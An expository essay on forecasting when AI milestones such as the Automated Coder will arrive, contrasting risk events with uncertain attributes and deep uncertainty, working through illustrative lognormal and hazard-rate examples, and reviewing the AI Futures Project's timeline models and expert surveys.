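# Discrete risk events and deep uncertainty in forecasts of AI timelines

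## Risk events, uncertain attributes and deep uncertainty

A forecast of AI timelines is an estimate of when artificial intelligence will first reach a defined level of capability, which forecasters call a milestone. Governments, companies and researchers use these estimates to decide how soon they need to prepare. The estimated dates range from the next few years to the second half of the century.

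One milestone is the Automated Coder, a term the AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes timeline forecasts, uses for an AI that can do all of an AI company's coding work. Nobody knows when the first one will arrive. A war over Taiwan, whose factories make most of the world's advanced chips, could cut the supply of hardware and delay the milestone by years, but that war may not happen. Nobody knows how capable an Automated Coder has to be either, and this requirement affects the date whether or not there is a war. Forecasters often measure capability by time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI system completes at a given success rate. An AI that can finish month-long tasks might be enough to replace every programmer in the company, or it might take one that can finish projects of several years.

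The war is a *risk event*: something that may or may not happen, with a probability below one, and that changes the arrival date if it does. The required capability is an *uncertain attribute*: a feature of the situation that is certain to affect the outcome, although nobody knows its value. The rate at which time horizons grow is another. Symbols make the difference plain. Let T be the arrival date and x the required capability, so that T = f(x). Every possible future has some value of x in it. Allow for a war, and the date becomes

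T = f(x) + I × D,

where D is the length of the delay and I equals 1 if the war happens and 0 if it does not. Forecasters may know as little about D as about x, but in the futures where I is 0 it makes no difference how large D would have been.

Some forecasters leave wars, laws and pauses out of their estimates. Others list these events and multiply their probabilities, or widen a single distribution to cover all the possibilities. A few decline to give probabilities at all. It is an open question whether the choice of approach makes the probabilities more trustworthy.

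### The vocabulary of project risk

The distinction is older than AI forecasting. Engineers who estimate the cost and opening date of a refinery or a railway have worked it out in most detail, because they have to decide how much money and time to set aside. The *Guide to Quantitative Risk Analysis* (2024) from AACE International, the cost engineers' professional association, defines an uncertainty as a risk with a 100% probability of occurring, "a risk condition, not a risk event". It defines a risk event as an occurrence with a probability below 100% that could help or harm the project.

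A second pair of terms, systemic and project-specific, sorts risks by where they come from. AACE International's glossary, *Cost Engineering Terminology* (2024), defines systemic risks as those that arise from the character of an industry, company or project, such as its culture, technology or complexity. Project-specific risks belong to the scope of one project, and their effects are more or less unique to it. *Systemic Risks and Parametric Modeling*, by the consultant John Hollmann, describes systemic risks as attributes of a project system and as the dominant driver of project uncertainty, and contrasts them with project-specific "events" and conditions. Every chemical plant has some degree of scope definition, new technology, and complexity in the plant and its execution, which Hollmann's *Improve Your Contingency Estimates for More Realistic Project Budgets* names as the chief attributes.

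The two kinds call for different arithmetic. For attributes Hollmann uses an equation of the form

contingency (%) = constant + A × (scope definition) + B × (complexity) + C × (estimating bias) + other terms,

in which the contingency is the average allowance to add to the basic estimate. The analyst rates each feature of the project and takes the coefficients from a regression on past projects. The probability that complexity will "happen" appears nowhere in the equation. For an event, the project team estimates a probability and an impact and multiplies the two, so that a 10% chance of a strike costing $20 million adds $2 million to the expected cost. Hollmann's reason for keeping both methods is that a team can readily estimate how likely a particular event is and what it would do, whereas only historical experience can reveal what a half-defined scope tends to cost. That is awkward for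 anyone who wants to borrow the approach for AI, since there is no file of earlier Automated Coders on which to run the regression.

"Systemic" and "project-specific" risks correspond only roughly to attributes and events. According to AACE International, project-specific risks are *most often* events, but soil is an exception because the ground is certain to differ from the plan, for better or worse. Australia's infrastructure department uses the same two categories in the Commonwealth of Australia's *Supplementary Guidance Note 3A* (2023), which lists subsurface conditions as a project-specific risk, along with delivery delays and legislative issues. In *Integrated Cost and Schedule Risk Analysis and Contingency Determination*, Cropley, Arrow and colleagues (2022) explain that the mismatch arises because engineers use two overlapping classifications. One divides risks by whether they are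 always present. The other divides them by how the analyst assesses them, and its systemic class usually includes all the ever-present risks and the smaller events on the project's list. An analyst who combines the two carelessly counts some risks twice. An AI forecaster can make the same mistake by extrapolating a historical growth rate, which already reflects the small setbacks of past years, and then adding a delay for small setbacks.

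For AI timelines, sorting risks by probability is more useful than sorting them by origin. To sort by origin, an analyst needs many projects within one system to separate the risks that affect all of them from those that affect only one, but a given AI milestone is reached for the first time only once.

David Hillson (2014), in *How to manage the risks you didn't know you were taking*, thinks that most practitioners think only of events when they talk about risk, and so miss many other risks. He describes four kinds of risk, only one of which is an event, such as a key supplier going out of business. The second is variability, as when a trial is certain to run and is planned for 15 days but could take anywhere from 10 to 25. The third, ambiguity, comes from lack of knowledge, for instance about a new technology or a competitor's intentions. The fourth, emergent risk, lies so far outside people's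 experience that nobody thinks to look for it. Variability and most of what Hillson calls ambiguity are uncertain attributes. However, he lists regulation both as an event (new constraints might come in) and as ambiguity (how the rules will develop), so the category evidently depends a good deal on how the analyst phrases the risk.

The meaning of "uncertainty" also varies. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes and publishes guidance on scheduling them. In GAO's *Schedule Uncertainty and Risk*, a risk is an uncertain event whose outcomes analysts can quantify, and uncertainty is a situation in which they know little or nothing about the outcome. Cost engineers instead use "uncertainty" for a risk that is sure to be present, and they can often give a reasonable range for it. GAO is not entirely consistent, since it also counts inherent variability and estimating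 error as uncertainty and allows that schedule analysis can quantify general uncertainty to some degree. It warns that definitions vary between organisations and fields of study. I think the problem with both vocabularies is that one word has to cover both whether something is sure to be present and whether anyone can quantify it.

### Deep uncertainty

In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the American economist Frank Knight used "risk" for chances that people can measure, by calculation or from a record of similar cases, and "uncertainty" for those they cannot. He gave the example of champagne producers, who lose a nearly constant share of their bottles to bursting and can treat the loss as an ordinary cost of business. A merchant considering a venture unlike any earlier one has no such record from which to estimate the chance of loss.

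The usual definition of *deep uncertainty* comes from the 2003 book *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, by Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes, policy analysts at RAND, an American research institute. It covers situations where analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities to put into it, or the value of the possible outcomes. The value of outcomes depends on what people want and matters less to a forecaster. The other two parts of the definition go further than Knight, since they cover disagreement as well as ignorance, and doubt about the model as well as its inputs. *Defining Uncertainty*, a paper by Warren Walker and colleagues from the same year, treats uncertainty as a matter of degree. Its scale runs from statistical uncertainty, where probabilities describe the situation adequately, through scenario uncertainty,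 where analysts can list the outcomes but cannot say how likely each is, to ignorance. The paper distinguishes this scale from the location of the uncertainty, meaning the part of the model in which it occurs.

Under deep uncertainty, a forecaster can still state a probability, but other informed people would have no compelling reason to accept it. Lempert and his colleagues therefore looked for ways to make decisions without agreed probabilities.

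Whether an uncertainty is deep is therefore a separate question from whether it concerns an event or an attribute. AACE International's glossary conflates the two by classifying discrete risk events under a subclass of Knightian uncertainty, which it defines as risk that nobody can quantify for lack of data or understanding. Knight's bottles are a counterexample, because each burst is an event and the producer knows the frequency of bursts very well. The classification is also hard to reconcile with the engineers' own practice of multiplying an event's probability by its impact. Uncertainty about either an attribute or an event can be shallow or deep, which gives four combinations.

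| | Analysts can defend a probability or distribution | Analysts cannot defend one, or cannot agree |
|---|---|---|
| **Risk event** | An earthquake stops production at a chip factory in Taiwan | The leading governments agree to halt large training runs |
| **Uncertain attribute** | How much chip performance per dollar improves over the next two years | How capable a system must be to do all of an AI company's coding work |

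Seismologists have long records of how often earthquakes of a given strength strike Taiwan, and engineers know something about what shaking does to a factory. There are no comparable records for a treaty to halt training. A forecaster might look to arms-control agreements, or to the pause that biologists observed on some genetic experiments in the 1970s, and would get a different frequency from each. Even on ordinary projects, according to *Assessing risk probability*, teams can estimate a risk's impact by imagining that it has occurred, but they have repeated difficulty judging how likely it is. The war over Taiwan probably belongs in the right-hand column as well. People publish probabilities for it, but if one forecaster says 1% a year and another says 5%, we have no record of similar cases with which to choose between them.

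In the lower row, a two-year forecast of chip performance is a short extrapolation from decades of data. Over thirty years, the same attribute moves to the right, because analysts begin to disagree about which physical and economic limits will apply. The capability required for an Automated Coder is already on the right. One forecaster may express it as a time horizon on self-contained test tasks, while another doubts that success on such tasks carries over to the untidy work of a real company. They disagree about the model, so widening the first forecaster's range would not resolve the second's doubt.

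Events that nobody has thought of are harder to account for. Even the best process could not predict some of what Hillson calls emergent risks. In Project Control Academy's *Q&As on Project Risk Quantification Methods That Work*, Hollmann says there are no "unknown unknowns", because in years of benchmarking he has never seen a risk occur that had not happened before. This may well be true of pipelines and refineries, which have thousands of predecessors, but the argument is much weaker for the first machine of its kind.

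### Borderline cases

In the same answers, Hollmann models weather in two ways. He gives ordinary variation around the expected weather a probability of 100% and a spread of good and bad effects around zero. He models a hurricane as a probability times an impact. Whether weather counts as an event or an attribute therefore depends on which part of it the analyst means, and the same approach works well for other awkward cases.

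Present methods may be unable to produce an Automated Coder without a new idea. Whether they suffice is an uncertain attribute, because the answer is already fixed. We also don't know when somebody will find the idea, if one is needed. If researchers are bound to find it eventually, the length of the wait is also an attribute, much like the length of Hillson's trial. If they might never find it, the discovery is a risk event, and it affects whether the milestone arrives at all. A lucky idea that isn't needed but speeds up progress is also a risk event, because the engineers' definition covers opportunities as well as threats.

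A shortage of training data can also involve both uncertain attributes and risk events. Language models learn largely from text written by people, which is in limited supply. How much usable text remains and how much progress slows as developers run short are uncertain attributes, while a court ruling that forbids training on copyrighted books is a risk event. A forecaster who writes "30% chance that data runs out" usually means a 30% chance that a continuous quantity is on the wrong side of some threshold, although the wording suggests an event. The quantity can be past the threshold without anything happening on a particular day, and the phrase omits how far past it is.

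A yes-or-no question about the form of a model is the easiest uncertain attribute to mistake for a risk event, because each answer can have a probability below 100% and the answer changes the predicted date. For example, time horizons might grow exponentially, with each doubling taking as long as the last, or faster than exponentially, with each doubling taking less time than the one before. Suppose a modeller gives the faster form a probability of 40%. The form of growth is still an uncertain attribute, because the 100% in the engineers' definition applies to the presence of the feature, and growth is certain to have some form. The 40% applies to one of the two values that the form can take in this model, and it measures the modeller's ignorance of which value is correct. A war is different because it is an event that may or may not happen, and that people could perhaps prevent.

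### Conditional forecasts and calibration

A forecast of any of this needs a milestone that observers could agree had been reached. The Automated Coder is a fairly good one, since a company either still needs people to write code or it does not. "Human-level AI", without further definition, is a poor one because it is vague. Unlike an uncertain attribute, which has a value that nobody knows, a vague milestone may have no date to discover.

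A *conditional forecast* applies only if a stated condition holds, for example that nobody slows development. Conditions suit risk events, because a forecaster can assume there will be no war, and there may in fact be none. They are less useful for attributes. Someone may forecast the date on the condition that a one-month time horizon is enough, but some level will be required in any case, so choosing one month is a guess about that level.

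*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance will happen. Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, so if a forecaster gives a single milestone a 70% chance of arriving by 2035, the outcome cannot show that 70% was wrong.

A forecaster can be well calibrated and still provide very little information. If a hundred technologies arrive evenly over the next hundred years, a forecaster who gives each one a 10% chance of arriving in each decade will have excellent calibration, because about ten will arrive in each decade. But the forecast is the same for a technology five years away as for one ninety years away, so it doesn't help a government decide this year whether to prepare for the first. The forecast lacks what statisticians call sharpness, which is concentration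 on a narrow range of outcomes. Making ranges too wide can also harm calibration. If ranges meant to contain the true date 90% of the time always contain it, the stated probability was too low.

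## What each kind of uncertainty does to a forecast

Risk events and uncertain attributes change a forecast in different ways, as the worked example below shows. Its numbers are illustrative and are not estimates from evidence about AI.

Suppose that T, the number of years until an Automated Coder arrives, follows a lognormal distribution, which means that the natural logarithm of T follows the bell-shaped normal curve. This suits a waiting time, because a wait cannot be negative and because errors about attributes tend to multiply. If time horizons take twice as long to double as a forecaster expected, the whole wait is twice as long. Let the median be 5 years and the standard deviation of the logarithm 0.8. About two-thirds of the probability then lies within a factor of e^0.8, or 2.2, of the median, which is to say between 2.2 and 11 years. The chance of arrival within t years is

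F(t) = Φ((ln t − ln 5) / 0.8),

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal curve below a given value. In words, the forecaster measures how far t is from the median on a logarithmic scale, divides by the spread and looks up the answer in a normal table. The chance of arrival is about 13% within two years, 50% within five and 81% within ten.

### A possible delay and a wider spread

Now add a 30% chance of one event, such as a war that begins at once and delays the milestone by 4 years:

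P(T ≤ t) = 0.7 × F(t) + 0.3 × F(t − 4).

There is a 70% chance of no war, in which case the baseline holds, and a 30% chance of a war that delays the milestone by four years. If there is a war, the milestone arrives within five years only if it would otherwise have arrived within one, which has a 2% chance. The overall chance of arrival within five years is therefore 0.7 × 50% plus 0.3 × 2%, or about 36%. The chance within two years falls to 9%, since the milestone can't arrive that soon if there is a war, and the chance within ten years falls to 74%.

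Suppose instead that there is no such event, but that the forecaster knows less about the attributes, and so doubles the log standard deviation to 1.6:

P(T ≤ t) = Φ((ln t − ln 5) / 1.6).

Dividing by a larger spread brings the value in the brackets closer to zero, which moves every probability closer to 50%. They become about 28%, 50% and 67%.

A possible delaying event, such as a war, can only move probability later, so it lowers the chance of arrival by any given date. Greater uncertainty about an attribute, such as the required capability, moves probability from the middle of the forecast to both ends, which raises the chance of arrival by an early date and lowers the chance of arrival by a late one. Forecasters who realise that they know less than they thought about the required capability should therefore raise their probability of arrival within two years, whereas those who have just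 thought of a possible war should lower it. The first conclusion assumes that the requirement could be either lower or higher than expected. If it could only be higher, the median also moves later, and the effect is much like that of a possible delay.

Published forecasts can be nearly as broad as the wider curve. Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, describes Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast of when AI will match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, has a median four years away and an 80% interval from 1 to 25 years. Ord's median for transformative AI, a different milestone, is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years. Lognormal curves with those intervals would have log standard deviations of about 1.3 and 1.4.

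The median alone does not show any of this. In the example, doubling the log standard deviation leaves the median at five years but raises the mean from about 7 years to 18, because a few very long waits pull it up. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom's survey of AI researchers, in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), has the same skew. When asked for the year by which high-level machine intelligence would be 50% likely, respondents gave a median answer of 2040 and a mean of 2081. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends quoting two points of the distribution, such as a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103 that automating all tasks or occupations becomes feasible.

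The formulas become unwieldy with more than a few uncertainties, so analysts use simulation instead. GAO's *Schedule Risk Analysis with Risk Drivers* includes both kinds of uncertainty in one simulation of building a house. Labour productivity has a 100% likelihood, so in every run it multiplies the length of the affected tasks by a factor between 0.95 and 1.10. A shortage of inspectors has a 30% likelihood, so it changes nothing in most runs but can double the length of a task in the others. Simulating the risks this way gave a wider spread of completion dates than putting a range on the length of each task. The possible war also slightly widens the 80% interval, from about 12 years to 13, but its main effect is to move the forecast later.

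### Recurring events and breakthroughs

A war, an earthquake or a financial crisis can come in any year, so a single probability of 30% is incomplete until the forecaster says over what period. The usual tool is a *hazard rate*, the rate at which an event occurs per unit of time, given that it has not occurred yet. If the hazard is constant at λ per year,

P(at least one event within t years) = 1 − e^(−λt).

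The chance of avoiding the event shrinks by the same proportion every year, and the chance of at least one event is 100% minus that chance. For the two forecasters who put the hazard rate of the war at 1% and 5% a year, the chance over ten years is about 10% and 39%. The second figure is less than ten times 5% because multiplying counts futures with more than one war more than once. A hazard rate can exceed 1 because it is not a probability. For example, an event that happens twice a year on average has a hazard rate of 2 and an 86% chance of happening at least once in a given year.

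Suppose the event has a hazard of 5% a year and again delays the milestone by four years, but only the first occurrence before the milestone causes a delay. The chances of arrival become about 12%, 43% and 74%. The ten-year figure matches that for the single 30% event, but the two-year figure is close to the baseline, because the event has only two years in which to occur.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which is about the chance of catastrophe during rapid AI progress, separates *state hazard*, which grows with the time spent at each level of capability, from *step hazard*, which grows with the capability gained, however fast developers gain it. The same distinction applies to delays. Earthquakes occur at some rate per century, so slower progress towards an Automated Coder is exposed to more of them. A law that legislators pass in alarm at a new capability is closer to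 a step hazard, because slower progress does not by itself make such a law more likely before the Automated Coder arrives.

If every occurrence causes a four-year delay, not just the first, a 5% yearly hazard adds an average of 0.2 years of delay to each year of work, so the expected wait grows by a fifth. Two interruptions a year of about five weeks each would have the same average effect. But so many small interruptions would mostly even out, and the forecaster could describe them equally well as a slower growth rate. A recurring event that is frequent and small enough can therefore be treated as an attribute.

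Events can also speed progress up. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a breakthrough that halves the wait:

P(T ≤ t) = 0.7 × F(t) + 0.3 × F(2t).

If the breakthrough happens, the milestone arrives in half the time it would otherwise have taken. The chances rise to about 21%, 59% and 85%, so the whole curve moves earlier. A forecaster who lists only wars, laws and pauses will get a later date than one who also lists possible breakthroughs.

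Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, examine what happens when progress consists entirely of such breakthroughs. In their model, AI systems do the research that improves AI, and improvements come at random moments. Each improvement makes the next one come sooner on average, until capability reaches infinity at a finite date, which they call the explosion time. (Real capability can't be infinite, so this date is only a marker within the model.) They keep the initial average pace the same and vary the size of the improvements. If each improvement raises capability by 10%, the explosion time falls between 13 and 21 months in 90% of cases, and within a year in 0.7%. If each one doubles capability, the 90% range is 10 to 32 months, and the chance of an explosion within a year is 14%. These figures illustrate the paper's theorems, and the one-year chances depend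 on how the model defines an equal pace. Still, if progress depends on a few large discoveries, both very early and very late dates can become more likely, as they do when an attribute is uncertain.

### Events that prevent arrival

A permanent ban, or a catastrophe that ends industrial civilisation, would prevent the milestone altogether. For these a forecaster needs the eventual probability, the chance that the milestone arrives at all within the period considered:

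P(T ≤ t) = P(it ever arrives) × P(T ≤ t, given that it arrives).

The chance that the milestone arrives by a given date is the chance that it ever arrives, times the chance that it arrives by that date if it ever does. A 10% chance of prevention therefore multiplies the baseline figures of 13%, 50% and 81% by 0.9, which gives about 11%, 45% and 73%.

| Illustrative forecast | Within 2 years | Within 5 years | Within 10 years |
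|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 13% | 50% | 81% |
| 30% chance of a four-year delay | 9% | 36% | 74% |
| Log standard deviation doubled | 28% | 50% | 67% |
| 5% yearly hazard of one four-year delay | 12% | 43% | 74% |
| 30% chance of a breakthrough that halves the wait | 21% | 59% | 85% |
| 10% chance that the milestone never arrives | 11% | 45% | 73% |

A possible ban and a possible four-year delay look almost the same in a ten-year forecast. They differ in a fifty-year forecast because the delayed milestone almost certainly arrives eventually, while with a possible ban, the probability of reaching it never rises above 90%.

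Medical statisticians have the same problem with patients who never relapse. Standard models of the time to an event rest on the assumption that everyone has the event eventually, and *Using mixture cure models to address algorithmic bias in diagnostic timing* gives autism as a case where this fails, since most children will never receive the diagnosis however long doctors follow them. The remedy is the formula above, which *A support vector machine-based cure rate model for interval censored data* traces to work by Boag and by Berkson and Gage. That paper also writes it as an equation for the time itself:

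T = J × T* + (1 − J) × ∞.

J is 1 if an AI milestone ever arrives and 0 if it never does, and T* is the arrival date if it does. If J has any chance of being 0, the mean wait is infinite, and if the eventual probability of arrival is below 50%, there is no median date. Müller and Bostrom allowed for this by letting respondents tick "never" instead of naming a year from 2012 to 5000. A respondent who thought the eventual probability was 85% could name the years by which the milestone had a 10% and a 50% chance of arriving, but would have to tick "never" for 90%.

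An attribute can also prevent arrival. In the model of Li and colleagues, an explosion happens only if r, which measures how far research effort outruns the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, is greater than 1. Using a distribution for r that matches a published range of 0.727 to 2.094, they calculate a 74% probability that r exceeds 1. In the other 26% of cases, the explosion never comes, even without a war or ban. When r does exceed 1, the chance of waiting more than ten years in the version of the model without random timing is 7.4%. The illustrative probability of an explosion within ten years is therefore 0.743 × 0.926, or about 69%.

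The same calculation shows how an uncertain attribute can stretch the late tail of a forecast. When r is only slightly above 1, progress barely accelerates, and halving r − 1 roughly doubles the wait. Since r could be arbitrarily close to 1, the wait could be arbitrarily long. When t is large, the chance that the wait exceeds t months is about 8.7/t, which falls so slowly that the average wait is infinite even though an explosion is certain. The random arrival of ideas produces a much thinner tail than ignorance about r. If r is known to be 1.386 and each improvement doubles capability, 95% of explosions come within 32 months.

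### The panel's forecast of AGI

The eventual-probability formula matters for reading surveys. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) made in April and May 2026 by a standing panel of AI experts and others. AGI here means a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% probability that more than half the panellists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If they do, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

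It is tempting to report this as "experts expect AGI by 2050", but 2050 is a median on the condition that the panel agrees AGI exists before 2100. Without that condition,

P(by 2050) ≈ 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%.

The corresponding figure for 2065 is 0.8 × 0.75, or 60%, so the unconditional median lies between those years, probably in the late 2050s. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting tournaments, also gave a median probability of 80% for AGI by 2100. Their conditional median was 2047, which implies a probability of about 40% by that year. The remaining 20% covers the possibilities that AGI comes after 2100, that it never comes, and that the panellists disagree about whether it has come.

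These products are approximate because the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the other. Suppose three panellists give eventual probabilities of 80%, 95% and 40%, and conditional chances of arrival by 2050 of 20%, 50% and 75%. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the panellists' own products are 16%, 47.5% and 30%, with a median of 30%. Multiplying each person's answers before taking the median avoids this problem. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* likewise computed a ratio for each respondent when estimating how much of the total risk of global catastrophe comes from AI.

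### When the two descriptions are equivalent

Before any news arrives, a forecaster who lists an event and one who draws a single curve can give the same forecast. The formula with the possible war, 0.7 × F(t) + 0.3 × F(t − 4), is a weighted average of two curves, which statisticians call a mixture. The mixture is itself a single distribution over dates, so someone who had never thought of the war could draw exactly the same one. An ordinary lognormal with a median of 6.5 years and a log standard deviation of 0.75 comes close, with chances of 6%, 36% and 72% compared with the mixture's 9%, 36% and 74%. Any rule that scores forecasts on the arrival date alone will give two identical distributions the same score.

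If the war breaks out tomorrow, the forecaster who listed it lowers the five-year chance from 36% to 2% and the ten-year chance from 74% to 59%. If a settlement rules the war out, the two figures rise to 50% and 81%. The forecaster had already worked out both revisions to make the original forecast, since 36% is the average of 50% and 2% with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The forecaster with a single curve still has to work out how far to move it, because the curve doesn't show how much of its width came from the possibility of war. This is harder with many events, which may also make one another more or less likely.

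News about attributes usually arrives more gradually, and the passage of time is part of it. If five years pass without an Automated Coder, the chance that one arrives in the next five is 61% under the baseline but only 34% under the curve with the doubled log standard deviation, because the wait is evidence that the requirement is high or that growth is slow. Years without an event also change its forecast when its hazard is uncertain. If a forecaster gives equal credence to a 1% and a 5% yearly hazard of war, the average is 3%, but after ten years of peace it should fall to about 2.6%, since peace was more likely under the lower rate. Someone who saw only the falling average might conclude that the world was becoming safer, although neither possible hazard had changed.

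In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) finds the same ambiguity in time-horizon data. A time horizon comes from a curve that plots an AI agent's chance of completing a task against the time a human needs for it. From the shape of such curves, several analysts had concluded that an agent's hazard, its chance of failing in the next minute, falls as it gets further into a task. Zhao proves that the curve cannot support this conclusion, because if tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, an identical curve can arise when the hazard stays constant within each task or when it rises.

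Repeated runs of the same task can distinguish between the explanations, provided that the runs are independent and the rest of Zhao's model holds. On one typical curve, at the task length where a single run succeeds half the time, Zhao's formula gives the chance that two runs of the same task both succeed as about 33% with one falling hazard that fits the curve, 36% with a constant hazard and 43% with a rising one. Nobody can rerun the first arrival of an Automated Coder, so its date cannot show whether a forecaster was right about the events or only gave a probability distribution of the right width. Evidence for that has to come from what happens before the arrival, such as whether the listed events occur and how far they move the date.

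## Forecasting what is technically feasible and leaving disruptions out

The simplest way to handle risk events is to assume that none of them happens. In the formula T = f(x) + I × D, the forecaster sets I to 0 and estimates only f(x). This gives a conditional forecast of how soon AI could reach a milestone if no war, law or pause delayed it. The AI Futures Project now publishes all its timelines in this form.

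### The case for leaving events out

Forecasters can model technical progress because there is data on it. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, has time-horizon measurements for models released since 2019. Forecasters can fit a curve to these measurements and check it against the next few models. There is no comparable data for treaties and wars, so a forecaster who includes them has to combine the curve with a guess, and a reader who disagrees with the guess can't easily remove it from the forecast.

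The conditional date is also the one people need when deciding whether to slow AI down. Suppose an Automated Coder would arrive in 2029 if nobody intervened, but forecasters predict 2035 because they expect governments to intervene. A government that relies on the 2035 forecast may decide there is no hurry and not intervene, in which case the Automated Coder would arrive in 2029.

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project describes as a recommendation and not a prediction, depends on a date of this kind. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, an AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, until 2040. If they had not acted, it would have come in 2030. Without the 2030 date, the AI Futures Project could not claim that the plan gains ten years.

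Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (November 2026) used a conditional forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to argue for a pause. They expect a Superhuman AI Researcher, which could replace all the human researchers at an AI company, to arrive in 2027 if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown. They therefore conclude that pausing frontier development or slowing it considerably is urgent. If their forecast had already allowed for a likely pause, it would have given a later date and made the pause look less urgent.

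Leaving politics out also makes revisions to a forecast easier to interpret. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 for technical reasons. For example, Kokotajlo now thought that time horizons were doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5, and he cut the horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. If the forecast had also included the chance of a treaty, readers would have had to separate the effect of news about AI from the effect of news about diplomacy.

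A forecaster can leave out events that would speed up progress as well as those that would slow it down. In *Jacob Hilton's Shortform*, Hilton considers when AI will become vastly superhuman at mathematics. He disregards both catastrophes and the possibility that AI will accelerate AI research, because other people discuss them widely. The AI Futures Project includes this acceleration but leaves out disruptions. Since nearly everything it leaves out would cause delay, its dates should be earlier than those in an unconditional forecast from the same people.

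### The AI 2027 timelines model

The project's *AI 2027* scenario came with *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), which forecast when a leading company would develop a *superhuman coder*, an AI that can do any coding task that the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. This is a somewhat higher bar than the Automated Coder. The forecast assumed no large-scale catastrophe (such as a solar flare, a pandemic or a nuclear war), "no government or self-imposed slowdown, and no significant supply chain disruptions".

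The simpler of their two models extends METR's trend. In March 2025 the best public system could complete 15-minute tasks 80% of the time. In each run of the simulation, the computer draws a required time horizon from a lognormal distribution and works out how many doublings it takes to get there:

n = log₂(required horizon / 15 minutes).

Lifland's median estimate of the required time horizon was ten working years, or 20,000 hours, which is about 16 doublings away. He thought an AI able to do six-month projects in a real company would be enough. But METR's test tasks are tidier than real work, and the people whose times set the standard were not the best experts, so he expected the horizon measured on such tests to be much longer by then. He was very unsure how much longer, and his 80% interval ran from one month to 1,200 years. Jurkovic's median was about a month and a half, with an interval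 from 16 hours to two working years.

The computer then draws the length of the first doubling from a distribution with a median of 4.5 months and an 80% interval of 2.5 to 9 months. The required horizon is also uncertain.

The form of growth is another, but it enters the simulation differently. In each run, the answer to the question "is growth faster than exponential?" is simply yes or no. Lifland gave "yes" a probability of 45% and Jurkovic 40%. If the answer is yes, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, so that n doublings take

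d × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

months, where d is the length of the first. If it is no, the doublings usually all take the same time, but there is a 10% chance overall that each takes 10% longer than the last. With the median values, the waits from March 2025 are as follows.

| Required time horizon | Each doubling 10% shorter | Doublings of equal length | Each doubling 10% longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic's median) | 29 months | 45 months | 71 months |
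| 10 years (Lifland's median) | 37 months | 73 months | 168 months |

The table covers only the time-horizon trend. The full model adds a median of four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtracts about one month because companies' internal systems are ahead of their public ones. It also allows for AI speeding up the research, which is why both authors got a median of 2027, earlier than most of the table suggests.

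Their second model starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and estimates when AI will do as well on it as the best humans. It then adds time for each remaining gap between those tasks and the work of an AI company. Lifland's median estimates were 3 months for AI to learn to handle large codebases and 6 months (80% interval 0.8 to 45) for it to learn to work without ready-made tests. He added 5.5 months for gaps he had not thought of. The simulated times are correlated, so when one gap takes a long time to close, the others tend to as well. If they were independent, long and short times would partly cancel out, and the range of dates would be narrower.

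This model does include one slowdown. Lifland and Jurkovic halve the growth rate of computing power from 2029, because companies may be unable by then to keep increasing their spending so quickly. The halving happens in every run that reaches 2029, so they treat it as part of how the technology develops. A law that halved the same growth rate would violate their assumption.

Finally, Lifland and Jurkovic used their judgement to adjust the results into all-things-considered forecasts. Lifland's median moved from the second model's 2028 to 2030, and Jurkovic's from 2027 to 2028. They said these forecasts took account of influences such as geopolitics and macroeconomics. This is hard to reconcile with the assumption of no slowdown, war or supply disruption, since those are the main ways geopolitics could delay AI development.

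### The AI Futures Model and its three anchors

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced both models with a single one, the *AI Futures Model* (2025). It is based on *effective compute*, the computing power used to train an AI multiplied by the efficiency of the software. The first stage extends METR's trend to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs, and calculates when a leading company will have it. A shortage of chips, investment or researchers therefore slows the trend, while AI assistance with research speeds it up. The second stage covers the time until an AI can choose and interpret experiments as well as the best human researcher, and the third covers the path from there to superintelligence.

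The median date for a superhuman coder was 2032, compared with 2027 or 2028 in the earlier models. Most of the change came from better modeling of how AI speeds up AI research, and the authors say that improving the model changed their views more than new evidence did.

The required time horizon remained a weak point. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear whether any finite time horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder. They therefore added two other ways to estimate how far away an Automated Coder is, and called all three methods "anchors".

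Their favourite is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so they extrapolate the gain, which is the uplift minus 1. In the simplest version,

months to Automated Coder = d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1)),

where u is today's uplift, U is the uplift at which an Automated Coder exists and d is the number of months in which the gain doubles. Kokotajlo's medians are 2 for u, 20 for U and 5 months for d. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

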